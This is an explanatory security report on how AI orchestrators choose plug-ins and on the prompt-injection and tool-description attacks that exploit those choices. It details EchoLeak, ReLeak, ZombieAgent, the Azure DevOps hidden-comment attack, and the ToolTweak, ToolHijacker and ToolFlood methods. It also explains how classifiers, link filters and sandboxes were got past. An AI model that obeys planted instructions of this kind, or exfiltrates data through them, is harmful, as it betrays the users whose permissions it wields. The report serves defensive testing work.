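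A model with no preferences would choose each tool 20% of the time. The researchers measured how far a model was from this by adding up the differences between each tool's actual share and 20%, then halving the total. For example, a model that picks one tool 60% of the time and the other four 10% each scores 0.4, because 40% of its choices would have to move to make the shares equal.

All seven models clearly favoured some tools over others. The average score for preferring particular tools ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score for preferring particular positions in the list ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's whole positional preference had been for the first position, the first tool would have received about 70% of the calls. Position mattered most when no tool was a clear favourite, which again suggests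 that choices between nearly tied tools are the easiest to influence.

The wording of tool descriptions also affected which tool the model chose. When Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the descriptions and parameter notes with random text, about 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices moved to a different tool. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved about 34% of choices. Changing only the tools' names had smaller and less consistent effects.

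This is some evidence for Microsoft's earlier advice that descriptions matter most, and against its later advice that names do. The comparison isn't quite fair to Microsoft, because all the tools in a group did the same job and the researchers did not test Copilot, where a name can also help a function become a candidate.

Testers can't reliably predict which tool a model will favour by reading the descriptions. The best predictor was how closely a description matched the request in meaning, but a linear model using this and six other features explained less than 40% of the variation in how often the models chose each tool. The models in the study are old, so the exact scores probably don't apply to current products.

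A new version of a model may choose different plug-ins. Blankenstein and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model extra training on text about one language-detection service, and that service's share of the calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. They also found that DeepSeek's choices varied unusually widely between their early runs, and later worked out that the company had silently updated the model partway through. They had been using an address that always serves the latest version, and the extra variation disappeared when they repeated the runs on a single version. A tester who saw the same variation in a product might mistake it for randomness and never find out that the model had changed.

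### How similar are ten runs of the same task?

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of how much tool calls vary. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, which gave 1,140 traces. The tasks ranged from "Find Alice's email and send 'Meeting moved to 3pm tomorrow'" to vague requests such as "Get me ready for the investor call". The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences had to start with the models.

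Yagubyan compared the order of the tool names in each pair of runs, using a measure called tool-sequence similarity. The measure takes the smallest number of additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one sequence of names into the other, divides it by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. A task's score is the average over all pairs of runs, and a score of 1 means that every run called the same tools in the same order.

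Suppose an employee asks the office assistant, "Email Dana a summary of my open tickets", and three runs produce these traces:

- Run 1: `find_tickets`, `search_mail`, `send_mail`
- Run 2: `find_tickets`, `send_mail`
- Run 3: `search_mail`, `send_mail`

| Pair | Smallest change | Longer trace | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs 1 and 2 | Remove `search_mail` | 3 calls | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |
| Runs 1 and 3 | Remove `find_tickets` | 3 calls | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |
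| Runs 2 and 3 | Replace `find_tickets` with `search_mail` | 2 calls | 1 − 1/2 = 0.50 |

The average is 0.61. Runs 2 and 3 are equally similar to run 1, but only run 3 avoids the ticket system and any instructions planted there. The measure counts changed calls regardless of what they do, so a security tester still has to read the traces.

Across all the models and tasks, the average similarity was 0.87. If every trace had three calls, this would mean about two in five pairs of runs differed by one call. The arguments varied more. To compare them, Yagubyan lined up the calls by step and divided the number of argument values two runs shared by the number of distinct values across both. The average of this measure, called argument consistency, was 0.69. Part of the gap between this score and a perfect 1 comes from runs that called different tools at the same step, which the measure counts as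 having no arguments in common.

Vague requests produced the most variation in both measures:

| Type of task | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Combining several tools | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Finding data | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Calculation | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Each type had only three or four tasks, so the small gaps between the first four rows may not mean much. The gap between the ambiguous tasks and the rest is more convincing. The model also affected the tool sequences. Llama averaged 0.71, while the other five models averaged between 0.87 and 0.92.

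When two runs differed, the first difference came at step one or two 60% of the time. Many of the tasks needed only two or three calls, so there were few later steps where runs could first differ. In the ticket attack, an early difference can decide the outcome, because a model that calls the inbox first may never read the planted ticket.

Mehta found a similar amount of variation in a different kind of task. Each of four models answered 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions required combining facts from several documents, and the models had tools to search for a document, read it and submit an answer. The average number of different sequences of tool calls in ten runs was 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Yagubyan counted between 1.6 and 3.3, depending on the model.

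The two studies differ more on early divergence. In Mehta's experiment, Llama's runs diverged by the second step on about half of the questions, but Claude's and GPT-5's did so on 4% to 6%. Early divergence may therefore depend a good deal on the model.

Neither study shows how often a current product switches plug-ins. Yagubyan's models all date from 2024 or 2025, and their temperature of 1.0 allows more variation than a lower setting would. But real tools return changing data, which could make the runs differ more. The agents also followed a simple loop with ten tools, without the search that a large catalogue needs. There was also no attacker, and a planted instruction might make the traces vary more if the model follows it only sometimes, or less if it follows it every time.

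### When a small difference in arguments matters

Yagubyan also checked whether the runs completed their tasks. When a model's tool-sequence similarity on a task was at least 0.90, 90.2% of the runs succeeded, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Argument consistency made no clear difference to success, and Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign. Much of it was trivial, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice".

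That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary use, but not for security. Suppose two runs both send an email to Dana, with different subject lines and text. They share only the recipient out of five distinct values, so their argument consistency for that call is 0.2. If the two emails are instead identical except that the second goes to an attacker, they share two of four distinct values and score as more consistent, at 0.5.

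Yagubyan's success check included important arguments. In the task about Alice, the email had to go to her address, so a run that sent it only to someone else would have failed. But the published criteria were whether the agent called the required tools, used suitable arguments and gave a complete answer. They don't mention extra calls, so a run that emailed Alice and then sent a copy to a stranger might have passed.

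Two calls to a tool that fetches web pages can look almost identical in a trace, even when one fetches a public page and the other sends private data to an attacker's server by including it in the web address. A tester who sees the same sequence of tools in ten traces still needs to compare the recipients, addresses and file names.

An orchestrator can also choose the same wrong plug-in every time, for example by sending a ticket question to the inbox in ten runs out of ten. Mehta found that models were right more often on questions where their actions varied less, partly because easy questions produce both correct answers and similar traces. But on 10% of the questions, Claude followed at most two sequences of actions in ten runs and its most common answer was still wrong.

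### Stable averages and unstable requests

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look surprisingly steady compared with the variation above. Its benchmark has 258 scenarios in which a model reads images, talks to a simulated user and finds the tools it needs among 511. GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 each succeeded in about 41.5% of the scenarios. Across three full runs per model, the standard deviation of the success rate was only 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi.

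These figures describe the average over all 258 scenarios, though, and many individual results can change without moving the average much. Suppose 39 of the scenarios had a 50% chance of success on each run and the other 219 always ended the same way. The number of successes among the 39 would typically be about three above or below its average. Three scenarios out of 258 is 1.2 percentage points, almost exactly the spread for GPT-5.4. So a benchmark this steady could contain dozens of requests that can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The 39 is only an illustration, because three runs are too few to estimate the real number.

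Bjarnason and colleagues found that, on one setup, the DeepSWE-preview agent solved an average of 34.4% of its tasks per run, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. From ten runs, they calculated that in five attempts the agent would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. More than a third of the tasks would therefore have mixed results, even though the overall score varied little between runs.

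A steady average isn't always precise enough to compare two models. In Mehta's simulation, ranking the four models after a single run of each question gave a different order from the full results 29.3% of the time, mainly because some of the models were less than two percentage points apart.

Repeated runs give much more consistent results on some tasks than on others. In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) used AI agents to test a car's infotainment system and repeated some of the tests. The results were stable for moderately complex tests, and the agents detected the known fault every time. In an office assistant, the orchestrator may choose the same plug-in all week for a question that clearly belongs to it, but switch between tickets, tasks and email for a question about "pending work". If the clear questions are far more common, the switching will barely affect the assistant's overall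 accuracy.

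## Which plug-ins an attacker can reach, and with whose permissions

An attacker can still exploit a plug-in that the orchestrator rarely chooses, by writing text that makes it choose that plug-in more often. For example, an assistant that almost never sends an email in response to a plain question about tickets might often send one if it reads a planted ticket containing instructions to do so. A security tester therefore has to know which plug-ins an attacker could get the orchestrator to call, and whose permissions those calls would use.

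### Reach and ordinary use

An attacker can reach a plug-in if input they can influence could lead the orchestrator to call it. They may type that input themselves, or it may be an email, ticket or web page that someone else's assistant reads.

Suppose the office assistant has grown to ten plug-ins, and a month of traces shows employees using only four: ticket search, mail search, document search and a web reader. Nobody asked about staff records, so the staff-records plug-in appears in no trace. An attacker can still reach it if a planted ticket can get the model to call it. Traces from ordinary use therefore give only a minimum count of the plug-ins an attacker can reach.

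An attacker can reach at most the plug-ins in the catalogue, and which of those are reachable depends on how the orchestrator builds the candidate set. In Copilot Studio's classic mode, an action is out of reach if no topic calls it. With Anthropic's tool search, a ticket that mentions salaries could prompt Claude to look for a payroll tool that was not in its context. A tester who can't see how the orchestrator builds the candidate set should treat the whole catalogue as reachable, because harmless traces can't prove that a plug-in is out of reach, however many the tester collects.

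The plug-ins an attacker can reach also depend on the victim. A personnel manager's assistant may have a staff-records plug-in that a salesperson's lacks, and an attacker can send the same email to both. A test from one ordinary account shows only which plug-ins an attacker can reach through that account.

An attacker's influence can also continue after the first message. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that began when the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link containing an instruction. Copilot then contacted the attacker's server, which replied with further instructions based on the information it had already received. Someone who inspected only the first prompt couldn't have worked out what data the attacker would take. Reprompt needed no plug-ins,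 so even a complete list of reachable plug-ins doesn't cover every way data can leave an application. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which didn't affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### The confused deputy

The ticket attack works because the assistant has authority that the attacker lacks. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an attacker tricks it into using its legitimate authority for the attacker.

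The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the name in 1988 with a story about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell it where to save debugging output, and one user gave the name of a file in that directory that held the billing records. The compiler overwrote them. The user didn't have permission to change the file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

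An assistant is harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. The compiler received the file name separately from the code it was translating, so its programmers could have checked whether the user had permission to use that file. A language model receives the employee's question and the text of the tickets together, so a permission check can show that the employee may read a document, but not whether the request came from the employee or from a ticket.

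The attacker's own permissions matter only for planting the text. After that, the attack depends on the victim's permissions, which are often broader than anyone intended. Microsoft says Copilot uses only data the user already has permission to view. However, People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* points out that old sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups can give employees access to files they have never noticed. In the article, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, argues that companies designed permissions for humans and relied on inconvenience to discourage the curious, whereas "agents don't get frustrated or tired". An assistant can find a forgotten salary file in seconds, whether it is following its user's request or instructions in an attacker's email.

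### Ten plug-ins and 720 chains

To steal data, an attacker usually needs plug-ins that can bring in text from outsiders, read private data, and send data somewhere the attacker can read it. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A plug-in that does only one of these things may look safe in a review, but the orchestrator can combine it with others that do the rest.

The table shows what each of the assistant's ten plug-ins can do. For simplicity, we assume that tickets contain nothing secret. "Yes" marks the obvious jobs, and "easy to miss" marks two that a reviewer might overlook.

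| Plug-in | Brings in outsiders' text | Reads private data | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket search | yes | | |
| Web reader | yes | | easy to miss |
| Mail search | easy to miss | yes | |
| Document search | | yes | |
| Staff records | | yes | |
| Mail sender | | | yes |
| Customer forum | | | yes |
| Currency converter | | | |
| Room booking | | | |
| Chart maker | | | |

With ten plug-ins available, the orchestrator can call three different ones in 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 orders. Judged only by their obvious jobs, two plug-ins can bring in the attacker's text, three can read private data and two can send it out. Calling one of each in that order gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 dangerous chains, or one in 60 of the possible orders. In one of these chains, the orchestrator calls ticket search, then staff records, then the mail sender.

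Counting the two less obvious jobs more than doubles this number. The web reader can send data out in the addresses it opens, and mail search brings in outsiders' text, because anyone can email an employee. That makes three plug-ins for each job and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, of which 21 use three different plug-ins.

The other six use one plug-in for two jobs, which makes them easier to arrange. In three of them, the web reader fetches the planted instructions and later opens the address that carries the data away. In the other three, mail search returns both the planted email and the private mail, so the attack needs only one more plug-in to send the data out. A tester who looked only for chains of three different plug-ins would miss all six.

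If the company installed an eleventh plug-in, which posts messages in a chat channel shared with suppliers, a reviewer might approve it quickly because it reads no private data. But the plug-in would raise the number of obvious dangerous chains from 12 to 18, because each of the six ways to bring in text and then read private data would gain another way to send that data out.

These are counts of possible chains, not probabilities. Some chains may never occur because the model doesn't follow the planted text or the user rejects the email. But an orchestrator under attack doesn't choose among the 720 at random, because the attacker needs only one dangerous chain and can write the planted text to request it. Testers therefore have to look for the dangerous chains deliberately.

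### When one ChatGPT plug-in triggered another

In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a demonstration of an attack that combined two of ChatGPT's first plug-ins. ChatGPT used WebPilot, a plug-in for reading web pages, to open a page that Rehberger had prepared. Instructions on the page led ChatGPT to read the user's email through a plug-in from the automation company Zapier. ChatGPT then put a summary of the email into a web address and opened it with WebPilot, which sent the summary to Rehberger's server.

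This is one of the six combinations that use the same plug-in twice. Rehberger called the technique "cross-plugin request forgery", after an older attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send commands to another. WebPilot and Zapier both worked as designed. The attack depended on ChatGPT choosing to call Zapier's plug-in while it was processing a web page.

The demonstration shows little about how often a current model would follow such a page, but the basic method has outlasted the 2023 plug-ins. In January 2026, The Hacker News described ZombieAgent, an attack that used planted instructions to steal data through ChatGPT's connections to outside apps. The attacker supplied a list of ready-made web addresses, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening the matching addresses in sequence. ChatGPT never had to write private data into an address,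 so a filter checking single requests for such data would have found nothing suspicious. A tester would have had to read the whole sequence of requests to see the leak.

ZombieAgent could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. Such an attack can affect later conversations, even if the user never opens the original content in them.

### A hidden comment in Azure DevOps

Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, holds source code, internal wiki pages and pipelines, which are automated jobs that build and test programs. Microsoft also publishes an MCP server that lets an AI agent work with all of these on a user's behalf. In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security showed that a contributor to one project could use this server to get information they had no right to see from another project.

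The attack began with a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague reviews before accepting. Its description can contain HTML comments, which Azure DevOps doesn't display. The human reviewer saw an ordinary description, but the MCP server passed the full text, including the hidden comment, to the reviewer's agent.

According to The Hacker News, when the reviewer asked the agent to look at the pull request, the agent started a pipeline in a different project, read a confidential wiki page there and posted the page's contents as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read them. The agent used the reviewer's permissions, which allowed every call. Manifold got the same result with two agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

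In the worked example's terms, the pull-request tool brought in the attacker's text, the wiki tool read private data, and the comment tool sent that data out to a page the attacker already had permission to read. A tester who watched only for traffic leaving the company would have missed the theft, because the data never left Azure DevOps.

Microsoft's server already had a safeguard against such text called spotlighting, which puts markers around outside content so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. The tools that return wiki pages and build logs applied the markers, but the tool that returns a pull request did not, even though the description of a pull request is an obvious place for a contributor to plant text.

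The attack had four preconditions:

- The attacker could write the text of a pull request.
- Someone's workflow passed that text to an agent.
- The reviewer had access to things the attacker could not see.
- The agent could run tools without asking for approval each time.

The third is common, because reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they review. The fourth was a setting Manifold chose for its test. With approval switched on, the reviewer could have noticed that a code review was starting a pipeline in an unrelated project, but companies that run reviews automatically have nobody present to notice.

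Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and didn't say whether it would change the server. It pointed out that an attacker needs write access to a project, and advised customers to review proposed changes before giving them to an AI tool. This advice doesn't help much with a comment the reviewer can't see in the normal interface. On 21 July The Hacker News found that the tool's current source code still lacked the safeguard. It knew of no use of the technique outside Manifold's tests. Those tests covered the version of the server that runs on a user's own computer, not the one Microsoft hosts.

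The orchestrator chose to use the pipeline and the wiki page, though a code review needed neither, and no data would have leaked if the agent had stayed with the pull request. The missing markers made those choices easier to influence, but adding them might only have made the attack fail more often, because spotlighting doesn't reliably stop planted instructions. The reviewer's broad permissions contributed as much to the theft. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the British environment department, notes that administrators can limit the server to certain areas, such as work items or wikis. An agent without the wiki tools could not have read the page through this server, whatever instructions the comment contained.

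### Leaks that need no unusual plug-in call

In the Azure DevOps attack, a tester could have spotted the strange calls in the trace, but other leaks come from steps that the application takes by default. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports on attacks by Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, against coding agents in the software repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one of these attacks, an agent read a bug report in a pull request, got approval to run the commands it contained, and posted their output in the discussion. Each command looked safe enough to approve, and the agent posted output by default, but together the two steps could publish secrets.

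Planted text delivered the attack, but Meged blamed the software around the model, which determined which commands to trust and how to handle their output. Google's Gemini CLI ran the command without enforcing a restriction that the operator had configured. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, information written by one stage of a job could become trusted input for the next. These flaws would have existed even if the orchestrator had always chosen sensible tools.

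Anthropic fixed each hole and paid Meged for reporting it, but Meged kept finding more. The last method recovered secrets without contacting an attacker's server, writing anything or leaving a log. A tester who only repeated the earlier attacks after each fix would have concluded that the problem was solved.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot has had the same difficulty with repairs. Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, reported a set of flaws called EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published them that June, after a fix. An attacker could steal data by emailing an employee, if the employee then asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

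According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the attack got past several defences. Microsoft's classifiers for planted instructions missed the email because it was worded as advice to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The instructions told Copilot to include an image in its answer, with private data in the image's web address. Copilot normally removed outside links, but it failed to recognise one way of writing them. The employee's browser would load images only from approved sites, so the attackers used an address at Microsoft Teams, an approved site that would fetch a page from any server on request. When the browser requested the image, Teams passed the data to the attackers.

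Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that uses a more powerful program to open files on its behalf. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, in which Copilot is the deputy.

EchoLeak did depend on a choice by the orchestrator, because Copilot had to retrieve the email. An email about one subject would turn up only for questions close to that subject. The researchers therefore wrote one long email with sections on many workplace topics, such as leave and staff training, so that a wide range of questions would match some part of it. In their demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

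After that, the attack needed no further plug-in, because it took data already in Copilot's context, such as the chat history and the files Copilot had fetched for the employee's question. The main flaws were in the classifier, the link filter and the list of approved sites. Better tool selection would have made the attack work less often, but an employee whose question matched the email would still have lost data. Microsoft confirmed that the attack had affected no customers.

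### ReLeak's three routes out of Copilot

The same research group, part of Cato Networks since September 2025, published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) on 3 December 2026, describing three more zero-click ways to steal data from Copilot. As with EchoLeak, the attacker sent an email and waited for Copilot to process it during an employee's normal request. Copilot then followed the instructions in the email, retrieved confidential information that the employee could access and sent it out.

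The ReLeak email instructed Copilot to search for information, whereas EchoLeak took what was already in the context. The ReLeak attacker could therefore target any email or document within the employee's permissions, even one unrelated to the employee's question. The orchestrator plays a larger part in this attack because it has to run a search that the employee never requested.

Microsoft's classifiers failed again. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot refused direct commands in the email but could be fooled by instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Once Copilot had the data, there were three separate routes out, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists with their official vulnerability numbers:

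| Route | What Copilot did | How the data got out | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image (CVE-2026-124115) | Put the data in the web address of an image in its answer | Bing fetched the address | 15 November |
| File (CVE-2026-124132) | Created a file containing an address with the data in it | Microsoft's background software opened the address | 11 November |
| Code (CVE-2026-78501) | Ran Python code in its code interpreter | The code got past the limits on network access | 17 September |

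The image route closely resembles EchoLeak, but uses Bing instead of Teams. Bing's web address was on Copilot's list of approved image sites at the time of EchoLeak, and an attack called SearchLeak had used it earlier in 2026. In SearchLeak, the victim had to click a link, and Bing's image search then fetched an address containing the stolen data, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. All three attacks used a Microsoft service that would contact an outside server on request. Copilot only had to write an image into its answer, so its choice of plug-in did not decide whether the data got out.

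On the file route, Copilot had to create a document, which the employee might not have asked for. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The data leaked later, when Microsoft's software processed the file Copilot had saved to OneDrive or SharePoint, which could be after the chat had ended. A trace that stopped at the final answer would show Copilot creating a file but not the request that sent the data away, so a tester could easily record the attack as a failure.

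The code route depended most clearly on the choice of tool, since it could leak data only when Copilot used the code interpreter. Microsoft's documentation said that the interpreter's sandbox, the closed environment in which the code runs, blocked outgoing network traffic. Running code should therefore have been safe even when an attacker asked for it, but the researchers found a way around the block. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity as high, at 8.6 out of 10.

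Each of the three routes worked on its own, so closing one would have left an attacker with two. An attacker could also have combined them, but the researchers didn't demonstrate all three in a single attack. A test of only the image route would have found a real flaw but missed most of the danger, including the file that leaked data after the conversation ended.

The researchers used AI agents to write malicious prompts and try them on Copilot. Agents suit an application whose behaviour varies, because they can try many wordings and repeat each one far more often than a person would. They may also have made the work faster. Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the EchoLeak team had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. Cato reported all three ReLeak flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, but those dates don't show how long the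 search took, and the team already knew Copilot well. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Punto Informatico reports how many prompts the agents tried or what share succeeded.

Microsoft closed the image route, the last of the three, between 87 and 109 days after Cato's report. Cato knew of no affected customers, but customers would have had trouble detecting a theft by the image or file route, because the final request to the attacker's server came from Microsoft's systems, not the customer's network.

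## Attacks that make the orchestrator choose the wrong plug-in

A planted email or ticket can influence the orchestrator only after a plug-in has fetched it. A plug-in's author can influence the choice more directly, because the orchestrator chooses plug-ins by their descriptions, which their authors write. It therefore relies on authors to describe their own plug-ins honestly.

An attacker who controls a description can use it in four ways. The table shows how each would look in the office assistant.

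| Aim | Example | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| Get the attacker's plug-in chosen | A rival ticket plug-in receives the employee's question about tickets | A call to the attacker's plug-in |
| Keep a legitimate plug-in out of the candidate set | Look-alikes fill every slot, so the model never sees `find_tickets` | A call to a look-alike, or no call |
| Change the arguments of a call | The model emails a report as asked, but to the wrong address | The expected call with one wrong value |
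| Influence the model through a description it merely reads | The currency converter's description makes the model search private mail | An extra call to a trusted plug-in, and none to the converter |

The last two are the hardest to spot, because every call goes to a plug-in that the company trusts. *MindGuard* (2025), a paper on defending against malicious descriptions, explains that an attacker might prefer this because an unfamiliar plug-in typically has no permission to do anything risky, and a permission system would detect an attempt. The mail plug-in already has the permissions the attacker needs.

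### Where honest optimisation ends

Honest developers also write descriptions to get the orchestrator to choose their plug-ins, and Microsoft and OpenAI advise them on how to do this. If the developer of a ticket plug-in mentions in its description that it can search by owner, the orchestrator sends it more questions about who owns a ticket, which helps both users and the developer.

Suppose the vendor then writes ten descriptions, measures how often a model picks each one and keeps the one picked most often, which truthfully mentions that the plug-in has 100,000 users. Websites test their wording in the same way, and Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) compare the milder forms of this practice to search engine optimisation in *ToolTweak*. But the number of users is almost no help in judging whether the plug-in suits a particular request.

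Because a true statement can still be part of an attack, a better test for separating attacks from honest optimisation is whether the new wording moves requests to a plug-in that a well-informed user would not have picked. If the competing plug-ins are equally good, the user loses nothing, although the other vendors lose business. If the sentence about 100,000 users diverts requests from a plug-in that would handle them better, or causes data to go to a company the user would have avoided, the vendor has manipulated the choice, even though the sentence is true.

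The same test works for descriptions that mention other plug-ins. A calendar plug-in's description may reasonably include an instruction to look up a colleague's address in the staff directory first, but there is no good reason for a currency converter's description to include an instruction to search mail. A scanner that looks only for instructions will have trouble telling these descriptions apart, because both contain an instruction about another plug-in.

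### Winning among equivalent tools

Models pick some tools more often than others that do the same job, and ToolTweak exploits this. The attacker is an ordinary vendor who can change a tool's name and description but not its parameters. The vendor sees all the competing tools, a sample of users' requests and statistics on how often the model picks each tool. In each of up to ten rounds, a language model writes a new name and description based on the earlier attempts and their selection rates.

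Sneh and colleagues tested this on ten groups of five equivalent tools, a design from Blankenstein and colleagues. They also tried a much simpler attack, which added the same few sentences of praise to any tool's description. As a defence, they had the model rewrite every description in neutral language before choosing. The table shows the average percentage of requests that went to the promoted tool.

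| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed praise | ToolTweak, rewritten | Fixed praise, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 | 30.1 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 37.5 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 | 32.7 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 27.2 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 32.7 |

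The fixed praise beat the automated search on five of the six models. Anyone can copy a few sentences, so this attack takes very little skill. The ToolTweak figures are also slightly inflated, because each is the best result from several rounds.

Rewriting removed most of the effect of the fixed praise, but less of ToolTweak's. The defence didn't change the tools' names, which the researchers found also strongly influence selection. When they let the attack adapt to the rewriting, its selection rates recovered to between 34% and 68%. They also tried to detect manipulated descriptions by their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. This failed because the manipulated descriptions had, if anything, lower perplexity than the originals. They were also longer, and the researchers suggest that a filter using both perplexity and length might work.

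### When the attacker knows the victim's tools

In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who wants requests for the data they contain, whereas a vendor may only want the revenue. They simulated ten workplaces, including IT operations and portfolio management, and gave each agent a made-up user profile with 11 personal details it was instructed not to disclose. The malicious tool had parameters for such details.

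This attacker can publish a tool but can't see the agent's instructions or the inside of the model. A language model writes a batch of names, descriptions and parameter lists, and the attacker measures how often an agent picks each one on sample requests. Each version then gets a score:

score = p + λ(p − p_parent)

Here p is the share of requests for which the agent picks this version, p_parent is the share for the version it came from, and λ sets the weight given to improvement. If λ is 0.5, a version picked for 60% of requests, up from 40% for its parent, scores 0.7, while a version picked for 65%, the same as its parent, scores 0.65. The search therefore continues from the first version, even though the agent picks the second more often.

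The published success rates of 81% to 95% apply only to an attacker who knows what field the agent works in and which tools it has. Mo and colleagues also tested an attacker without this knowledge, and tried instructing the agent to reject suspicious tools. The table shows the attack's success rates in per cent.

| Model | Knows the field and tools | Doesn't know them | Doesn't know them, and agent has the rule |
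|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6 | 83.1 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 76.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.5 | 39.0 | 33.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 | 23.1 | 11.2 |

An attacker who publishes one general-purpose tool is therefore much less dangerous to some models than you would expect from the headline. The rule gave some protection against that attacker, but hardly any against the informed one, who still succeeded 77% to 94% of the time. Having a model rewrite the user's request before the agent saw it did almost nothing, which isn't surprising, since the attack is in the tool's description.

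Even without the search, the informed attacker succeeded 72% to 90% of the time when the researchers simply asked a language model to write appealing tool descriptions. On three of the four models, the agent still completed at least 97% of its tasks under the full attack, so a user would have had little reason to suspect that a tool had collected their details.

### Getting past the search as well

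In these experiments the model could see the malicious tool from the start. When the catalogue is large, the tool must first get into the candidate set before the model can choose it. ToolHijacker, which Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) presented in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, handles these two steps separately.

The attacker knows which task to hijack, such as answering questions about the weather, but can't see the catalogue, the search software, the model or the users' requests, and can't send test queries. The attacker therefore builds a practice system with invented requests, invented tools and a different model. Half of the malicious description summarises what the requests have in common, so that the search will find it. The other half is written to make the model choose the tool. An attacking model writes several versions of this half, tests them on the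 practice system and refines the most successful ones.

Shi and colleagues tested what each half contributes on one task with GPT-4o. With both halves, the tool always reached the candidate set, and the model chose it 99% of the time. With only the search half, the tool still always reached the candidate set, but the model chose it just 5% of the time. With only the persuasive half, the tool reached the candidate set 65% of the time, and the model chose it for 63% of requests, which is nearly every time it was available. A tester who sees a suspicious plug-in in the candidate set but never in the calls may be looking at an attack that has only the search half.

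The main experiments tested eight models on two catalogues, using seven tasks with 100 requests each per catalogue. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 96% of the time in a catalogue of 199 tools and 85% in one of 9,650. A variant that uses the practice model's internal calculations did about as well overall. The lowest success rate for either version was 70%, against Claude 3 Haiku. Crude commands to pick the tool succeeded at most 32% of the time against GPT-4o, mainly because the search seldom found them.

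The target models had to name exactly one tool. A real assistant can answer without a plug-in or ask the user a question, so some of these successful attacks might have failed in a product.

The defences did badly. The attack succeeded at least 87% of the time against models trained with StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that teach a model to ignore instructions in data. The malicious descriptions contained no obvious command for those models to ignore. One detector, which checks whether a suspect text stops a model from carrying out a simple test instruction, missed every malicious description. A perplexity check on short stretches of text missed six of the seven descriptions that the main version of the attack produced for the smaller catalogue. The detection rates are very rough because there were only seven descriptions per catalogue, but the detectors clearly didn't work well.

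### Hiding the right plug-in

In a ToolHijacker attack, the model still chooses between the attacker's tool and legitimate ones. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) describes how an attacker can fill the candidate set with fake tools, so that the model never sees a legitimate one.

The search in their experiments matches by meaning and selects the five tools whose descriptions are closest to the request. The attacker controls all five slots when

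a₅ < b₁

where a₅ is the distance from the request to the fifth-closest fake tool, and b₁ is the distance to the closest legitimate one. If the closest legitimate tool is at a distance of 0.35, five fake tools at 0.30 or less will hide it. Four fake tools at 0.30 and a fifth at 0.40 will not, and the legitimate tool gets the last slot.

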